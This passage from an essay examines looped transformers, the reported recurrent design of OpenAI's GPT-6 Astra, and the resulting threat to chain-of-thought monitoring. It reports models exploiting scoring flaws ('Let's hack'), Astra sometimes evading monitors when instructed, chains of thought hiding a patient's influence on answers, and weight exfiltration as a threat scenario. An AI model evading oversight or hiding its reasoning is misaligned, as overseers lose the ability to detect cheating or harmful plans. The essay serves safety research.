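The saving grew with the budget, but that trend may not continue. At ten times the larger budget, beyond any model in the study, the predicted saving is about 20%, and two of the three intervals extend to zero. The second pass mostly chose the same experts and attended to the same tokens as the first, and it strengthened the first pass's results without replacing them. This looks more like refinement than the next step in a chain of thought.

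The advantage on benchmarks was somewhat larger than expected from the lower loss, and it was largest for code among the kinds of training text. Looping therefore looks like a modest improvement in efficiency when everything else is equal.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

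Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a public post that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he neither confirmed nor denied that Astra repeats layers. When Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to the post.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, presents the loop as a fact and writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Neither Pachocki's post, which Raschka quotes in full, nor the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions looping.

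Raschka thinks Astra very likely repeats layers, but credits most of its performance to better training methods and data. That fits the results of comparisons at equal computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a much larger reduction than the 6.8% to 18% in *SMELT*. Reductions that large are more plausible for parameters than for computation, because running one layer twice takes as much arithmetic as running two different layers.

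Several designs fit a factor of two. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, but suppose it had 100 layers. Astra could have 200 different layers, 100 layers that run twice, or 50 that run four times. In each case, a chain of dependent operations could run through at most 200 layers, counting repeats, before the model has to write a token. Even if the report is right, Astra would still depend on written steps for long calculations.

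The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained Astra to use many passes and has limited it to a few for now. The company could then increase the number with little effort. The research version of Inkling shows that increasing the number can work, at least up to twice as many passes as were used in training. Pachocki's statement covers present models and sets no limit for future ones.

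OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a figure for serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues measure it. They point out that the measure follows from a model's architecture, training method and planned use, so a developer can calculate it before training begins.

### Why shorter chains do not prove looping

If a model does more in each step, it should need fewer steps. Thinking Machines Lab observed this directly in its research model, whose chains of thought became shorter as the number of passes increased. Astra also writes less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the two are equally accurate, although Raschka notes that it doesn't use fewer tokens overall across its effort settings. Astra's shorter output isn't clear evidence for the loop.

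But chains also get shorter for other reasons. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and spends less text correcting them. Raschka compares Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model of the same generation. Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, which Raschka attributes to Sol being more capable. Training can also shorten chains without any change in architecture, as when Li, Zhong and colleagues rewarded models for skipping steps.

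Depth alone also has a limited effect. If serial depth is the only constraint, a calculation that takes 1,000 written tokens in a 60-layer model still takes at least 500 when each token goes through 120 layer applications. Doubling the depth could therefore at most halve the chain, and only if the model had been using all its layers at every step. A larger reduction would need another explanation. Better training could explain a smaller one as easily as repeated layers could.

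Looped models don't always write less than others, either, so the length of a model's chain of thought is not a reliable sign of whether it loops. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Mini with Qwen3.8 27B, which gets the same overall score on the firm's benchmarks. Inkling wrote about 152,000 tokens per task and Qwen about 110,000. Inkling still needed much less computation, because each token uses 5.4 billion parameters, counting repeats, compared with Qwen's 27 billion.

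The Thinking Machines experiment is more informative because it changed only the number of passes and kept the weights the same. Nobody outside OpenAI can run that experiment on Astra. Comparing Astra with Sol when neither can write any reasoning would come closer, but even a large gain for Astra could come from better training or from more layers without a loop.

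## What is gained and lost by moving reasoning out of text

Only words can return to a model's first layer, so the model has to write down part of any calculation too long for a single pass. Writing slows the model down but lets people read some of the work, and developers search that text for signs of cheating or harmful plans. If models passed hidden states between steps instead, they might need fewer steps, but developers would lose much of this evidence.

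### Why the bottleneck makes reasoning readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, because text is the only way back from a later layer to an earlier one. They also assume that the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of a company's computers, probably take long planning, and that a model trained on human writing will by default use words much as people do. If all this holds, a model planning such an act has to write part of the plan in a form people can read.

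Models also write down reasoning that they could have done without text. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. They trust the propensity less than the necessity, because it could disappear, or a model could suppress it when it detects that someone is reading.

Reinforcement learning on final results puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good, so the chain can contain things that training would penalise in an answer. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their work was scored. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

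The depth argument shows that models need to write some text, but much less than they actually write. Suppose a 60-layer model does one lookup per layer and has to follow a table through 500 rows without a shortcut. It needs nine passes, so it has to write only eight intermediate row numbers. With 120 layers, it needs to write only four. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a related objection from Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute. Experts on circuit complexity told Irving that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low, and Irving considers a limit in the hundreds no real limit.

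The argument doesn't cover harmful acts that take little reasoning, such as deleting files with a single command. Even on a hard task, a model might write out only the harmless part. For example, it could plan a large program in text but decide within one pass to leave a flaw in it. The words in the reasoning could also come to mean something different from what they appear to mean.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may lack the information the monitor needs, it may contain that information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. Missing information is the hardest to fix, because a better monitor can't recover it from the text.

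New architectures mainly threaten the premise that text is the only way to carry information from a model's later layers back to its earlier ones. When Sheffield and colleagues measure serial depth, they count a step as readable only if the model writes symbols whose meanings come from pretraining on material such as human text. This excludes hidden states, averaged tokens and the invented symbols of Abstract Chain-of-Thought. For a model with 60 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, their approximation gives the following serial depths over 1,000 steps.

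| Design | Longest chain of operations between readable steps |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 4,740 |
| Written chain of thought, all layers run twice | 9,480 |
| Hidden states fed back at every step | 4.74 million |

The last figure applies even if the model also writes a word at every step. Latent feedback could therefore mislead a reader, because the model still writes ordinary text but can do a long calculation without passing it through that text. By comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models with a written chain of thought.

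### Whether developers will give up text

Forecasters disagreed in 2025 about whether the first AI systems to transform society would reason mainly in text. A prediction market set up by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, cited in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, put the chance at 47%. Roger's definition of reasoning in text allows up to 100,000 large operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, between readable steps. The essay counts 470 of these in one pass through Qwen3-235B, so a model of that depth could repeat all its layers about 200 times between readable steps and still count as reasoning in text. The essay uses a stricter limit of 10,000 operations, or about 21 repetitions.

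HybridAgent's developers estimated that reasoning partly in vectors made their agents about three times cheaper to run, which is one reason to expect a switch. AI 2027 stresses how much information a token discards. The essay adds that the main obstacle, the loss of parallel training, matters less as companies use more computation for reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its attempts step by step anyway. Companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two were about equal. In principle, a model that can also reason in vectors can do everything a text-only model can.

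The AI safety researcher James Chua argues that it is easier for models to keep reasoning in natural language. The text they learn from already contains reasoning in words, and there is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. A model that reasoned in vectors would also have to translate its private concepts back into language to write essays and code for its users.

The research group Epoch AI points out that training time limits how deep a pass can be. A deeper pass takes longer, so a six-month run completes fewer rounds of training. Beyond a certain point, developers can't make up for this by processing more text in each round.

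Readable reasoning also has commercial value, because developers and customers use it to find out why a model made a mistake. One commenter on the essay thought it could also improve training, because a model could review a failed attempt, insert a correction, continue from there and learn from the improved version.

Safety concerns alone may not stop companies from adopting latent reasoning. The essay's author thinks they are unlikely to keep using readable reasoning for long if it turns out to be much less capable, and another commenter expected every company to switch in that case.

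Moving reasoning out of text has so far made models only modestly more capable, whether through latent feedback or loops. Loops at least keep training parallel and the output in words, and companies already release looped models. A gradual increase in the work done before each word therefore seems more likely than a sudden move to vectors. It would also be harder to notice, because there would be no obvious point at which text stopped being necessary.

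### The dispute over Astra

The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that Astra uses recurrent depth and that the technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the filler tests on competition problems, wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of swear words, according to Hashim.

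In the reply where he said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Jakub Pachocki agreed that chains of thought were becoming harder to monitor, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

All three had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak, in which they asked developers to publish monitorability results for their models and to document any decision to use an architecture without a readable chain of thought. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, developers file the monitorability results with the EU's AI Office.

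OpenAI did publish results, in Astra's system card. In March 2026, OpenAI had still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, but by September it reported a substantial decrease. In its tests, a second model acts as the monitor. It reads Astra's chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer. The score is

share of true cases detected × share of false cases correctly cleared

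A monitor that gets 80% of the true cases and 90% of the false ones right scores 0.72. Monitor scores were lower for Astra's chains of thought than for GPT-5.6 Sol's at most chain lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, which were more often empty or lacked the evidence the monitor needed. Among longer chains of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared.

In a test on health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the chain of thought still gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. The monitor did better with Astra than with Sol when it had access only to actions and final answers, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged such influences, but it generally did worse with Astra than with Sol when it had access to everything.

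When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text. OpenAI released the model anyway, because other tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to follow safety and security restrictions.

Astra also depends less on written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning text than earlier models could. It also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a smaller increase, to roughly four times Sol's horizon and seven times GPT-4's. Astra could use statistical tricks on some of the long but simple problems, so part of that increase may not come from longer serial reasoning.

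The post concludes that depth is a poor guide to what a model can do without writing. But a sevenfold gain doesn't clearly conflict with Pachocki's figure. In a comparison of open models, which *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites, 1.3 times as many layers went with twice the time horizon. At that rate, twice as many layers would go with a horizon longer by a factor of

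2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

This is a rough guide, since the comparison had several confounders and repeated layers probably help less than different ones. Still, doubling the depth could let a model write much less, though it would not be enough for very long hidden calculations.

Later evidence partly supports Pachocki on the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that models are better at reasoning without written steps if their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of this link. Pretraining gives a model one pass per prediction, so a model that predicts better has probably learned to do more in one pass. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training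 on text written by models can give a model more control over its chain of thought, which makes the chain less trustworthy.

However, the same work found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but that statement doesn't address the shorter chains, which account for most of the decline. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka sees no proof of this.

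The best direct test of looping is much smaller. When Thinking Machines Lab added passes to its research model, the chains of thought got shorter but stayed legible, and the model did not show more sabotage in tests. Chains of thought will probably become less informative even without new architectures, and outsiders can't tell how much Astra's architecture added to the decline.

### Reading hidden states instead

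If less of the reasoning is in text, developers could try to read the vectors instead. Researchers have recovered intermediate results from hidden states at filler dots, but those results were numbers, which the model has tokens for. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that a vector is useful to a model only where it holds something the chosen token would lose, so converting it to the nearest words discards the useful part. Feeding vectors back into the model amounts to one very long forward pass, so the vectors are about as hard to translate as any other hidden state.

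Nobody has a set of vectors with correct translations to train a translator on, either. One earlier approach trained a translator to infer what situation had produced a vector. But if a user asks for secure code, one vector might mean that the model will write it faithfully, and another that it will deceive the user. This translator would treat them as the same because both arise from the same request.

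A method for interpreting hidden states can also seem to work when it doesn't. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, separated the cases perfectly after every pass. But they did equally well on the model before reinforcement learning, and even on the input embeddings. Knowing whether the leak was present gave almost the same result, so the probes showed nothing about what the model had learned to do with the leak.

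Looped models may be easier to read than other latent designs. A commenter on the essay about Astra who had worked on the looped model by Geiping and colleagues reported that the state after each pass could be turned into meaningful words. Another commenter expected this to work best in models trained with a varying number of passes, because such a model has to be able to answer after any pass, which keeps its intermediate states close to words.

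Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, describe hidden states in ordinary sentences. Sheffield and colleagues don't count these sentences as a readable step if training put strong pressure on them to preserve information about the hidden state. Under that pressure, the words could become a code that only the network can decode.

OpenAI is studying monitors that read hidden states but acknowledges "real uncertainty" about whether this and its other efforts will preserve its confidence in monitoring. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* finds no promising backup plan at the company. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

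The other option is to keep the text informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* added a training objective for this and improved monitoring even in models where it had deteriorated, but did not settle whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Such training can make a model more likely to write down its reasoning, but the model still won't need to if it can finish the task in a single pass.
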